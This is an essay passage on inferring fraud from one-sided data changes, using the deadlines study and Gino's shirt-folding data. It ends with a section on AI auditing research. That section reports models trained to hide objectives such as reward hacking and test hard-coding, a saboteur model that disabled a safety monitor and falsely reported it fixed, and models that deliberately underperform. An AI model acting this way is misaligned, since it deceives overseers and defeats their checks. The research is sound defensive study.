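The coin toss assumes that mistakes raise grades as often as they lower them and that each change is independent of the others, although a single wrong formula could alter many grades at once. Another calculation avoids some of this by taking as given that six grades rose and seven fell, so that the result depends only on which students they belonged to. There are 1,716 ways to choose which six of the 13 students had their grades raised. Only 8 of these include all five students who spread out their deadlines, since the sixth can be any of the other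 eight. Those 8 favor the hypothesis as strongly as the totals allow, and the probability of getting one of them by chance is 8/1,716, or about 0.005.

Both calculations also assume that the investigators knew which result somebody wanted. The paper had three main findings about these students, and an investigator who tried all three and kept the best match would have to multiply the probability by up to three, which would still make it only about 0.005 by the coin-toss method. Uri and colleagues also found independent support for their choice. Before they saw the 2001 draft or the reviewers' letters, they had guessed that a reviewer had demanded the finding, and either source could have proved them wrong.

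The letters also show a motive. The Office of Research Integrity counts motive as evidence of intent, and one example it gives is acting in response to referees' comments. The original grades could not have satisfied the reviewer, because students who spread out their own deadlines averaged 84.91 while those with imposed deadlines averaged 88.76, a significant difference (p = 0.006).

A one-sided pattern is even harder to explain as a habit when the prediction has several parts. Joe, Leif and Uri (2026) applied the same reasoning in another Data Colada post, *Data Falsificada #5*, to a 2011 paper on leadership by Adam Grant, Francesca Gino and David Hofmann. Teams had ten minutes to fold as many T-shirts as they could. The hypothesis was that an outgoing leader would help a passive team but hold back an active one. Grant had obtained an early data file from a research assistant, and the bloggers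 compared it with the file behind the published results. Of the 159 people in both files, 29 had different shirt counts.

Someone who regularly missed the last shirt on the pile would lower the counts in every team, which would not support this hypothesis. To support it, changes would have to raise the counts in two kinds of team and lower them in the other two. The research assistant had warned that the early file might be imperfect, since colleagues may have corrected some values later. The bloggers replied that small random corrections would not come close to explaining the differences, and they present the comparison as evidence of fraud. The published file lists Gino as its author, but this again identifies an account and not necessarily the person using it.

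### Innocent ways to get a one-sided pattern

Ordinary errors can lean in one direction. Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts found that about 18% of the statistical results in psychology papers were wrong, and that the errors often matched what the researchers expected (their summary appears in *More bad news the misreporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, Andrew Gelman's blog, 2011). *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values. One paper in eight contained an error that may have changed a conclusion, and such errors were more common among results reported as significant.

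Some of those authors may have rounded a p-value down on purpose, but honest people can produce the same pattern by correcting errors selectively. Suppose a data file contains 20 typing errors, ten that help the hypothesis and ten that hurt it. The disappointed researcher rechecks the participants who did not behave as predicted and corrects the ten errors that hurt. Every correction is accurate, and all ten favor the hypothesis, which would happen by coin toss only once in 1,024 times. The ten helpful errors remain because nobody had a reason to look for them.

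The table below shows how much this matters when at least 12 of 13 changes help. The last column also assumes a 10% chance that the changes were deliberate, before considering their direction, and a 90% chance that deliberate changes would be this one-sided. Both figures are invented for illustration.

| Share of honest changes that help the hypothesis | Chance that 12 or more of 13 help | Probability that the changes were deliberate |
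|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17% | 98% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 89% |
| 70% | 6.4% | 61% |
| 80% | 23% | 30% |

If four in five honest changes helped the hypothesis, the direction of the changes alone would not meet the federal standard. Nobody has measured how often honest changes to raw data help the hypothesis, so investigators need evidence that distinguishes between the particular explanations.

In the deadlines study, selective correction would require some enormous mistakes. Each of the five components counted for a fifth of the final grade, so lowering a final grade by 20 points means lowering one component by 100, or several by smaller amounts. An instructor might have to discover that a student with full marks on the exam deserved zero. A real correction should also have changed the component grades, but these still added up to the old final grade.

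The instructor might also have adjusted some grades at his discretion, or applied the course's penalty of 1% for each day a paper was late. But the published paper says that every student submitted on time, and a penalty cannot raise a grade. A stronger objection to both explanations is that any adjustment made as part of the course would already have been in the grades when the authors wrote their first draft, and the statistics in that draft match the unadjusted grades.

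Another possibility is that the file was scrambled by accident, which Uri and colleagues note has happened twice to one of them. Sorting a spreadsheet could have moved some final grades into other students' rows. The section's average would then stay at exactly 85.76, so the unchanged average is no evidence against a scramble. A scramble would even push the grades slightly in the favorable direction, because students who spread out their deadlines had somewhat lower original grades than the others, and shuffling tends to raise low grades and lower high ones. But shuffled grades would differ from the originals by all sorts of amounts, many of them fractions, whereas the differences found here were limited to a few whole numbers.

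The direction of the changes cannot rule out a motivated helper. A research assistant who knows the hypothesis and wants to please the professor would make the same changes as a professor who wants to publish. The pattern shows that somebody wanted the result, but a finding of misconduct has to be about a particular person's state of mind. *Francesca Gino’s Best Case Against The Harvard Business School* (Byrne, 2025) reports a related objection from Gino's lawyers, who argue that no witness or email supported the Harvard committee's view of her intent. This is a weak defense, because someone working alone would be unlikely to leave such evidence, but without it the case depends on who had access to the files and when.

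### When nobody knows the aim

All of these inferences depend on a good guess about what the cheat wanted. In science the guess is usually easy, because the paper states its hypothesis and journals prefer results that support it. Investigators of the deadlines study also had an old draft and the reviewers' letters, which the person who changed the grades could not alter. The other section's grades showed them what honest grades looked like.

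The coin-toss calculation works only if the suspected aim is already known. An investigator who found the 13 changed grades with no paper attached could sort the students by age, sex, nationality, seat in the classroom or friendship with the instructor, and check each time whether the changes favored one group. If each theory had an independent 0.17% chance of fitting 12 or more of the changes by luck, the chance that at least one fitted would be 16% with 100 theories and 82% with 1,000. An investigator who tries enough theories will find an apparent purpose behind random errors, and can trust it only if it also predicts something new, as the theory about the reviewers did.

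Investigators can also miss fraud because they don't know the motive for it. The panel that cleared Imanishi-Kari saw no reason why anyone would have invented such odd data. This argument is sound only if the panel could think of every reason a scientist in her position might have had for inventing them.

### Blind audits of hidden objectives

Past fraud cases cannot show how well investigators do at the harder task of finding a hidden aim, because the aim was nearly always obvious. AI safety researchers have tested this more directly. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and not to reveal it, then asked people who did not know the objective to find it. As in the experiments with paid fabricators, the researchers knew the right answer.

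Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early version of this game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what its developers intended. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and one objective are too few to give a success rate, and people can play only once because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a follow-up, also in 2025, in which AI agents replaced the human teams and could repeat the search as often as needed.

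Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors were more like habits, such as flattering every user, while others were more like secret aims, such as slightly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

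| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a method that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The "honesty" method did harm because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest kind of model and 22.2% with the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behavior from examples instead of written descriptions, and the researchers had then penalized them for confessing. With these models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

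Often the agent had the evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. A tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to the input and output format of programming contests, which was close to the correct explanation, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries describing this but attributed it to flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a theory about a model is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. A fraud investigator usually doesn't have to think of one, because the suspect paper's hypothesis supplies it.

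Investigators do better when they know roughly what to look for. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models and asked which were trying to sabotage Anthropic, the company that made them. He could read about 2,100 test conversations between the models and an automated auditor. Within two hours he correctly identified the three saboteurs and the two harmless models. The test was also easier because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's detection rules and reported that it was fixed.

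Even so, the automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of notes. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious conversations.

Detection also works poorly when models hide an ability rather than an aim. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models deliberately did badly on tests. It classified one correctly, then two once it could retrain the models.

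Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise unintentionally. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that training a model narrowly on one behavior changes a small, readable part of its internals, whereas a behavior that emerged on its own might leave more diffuse traces. Their investigator was a small model. A stronger one might produce better theories, but a stronger target might also be better at concealment.
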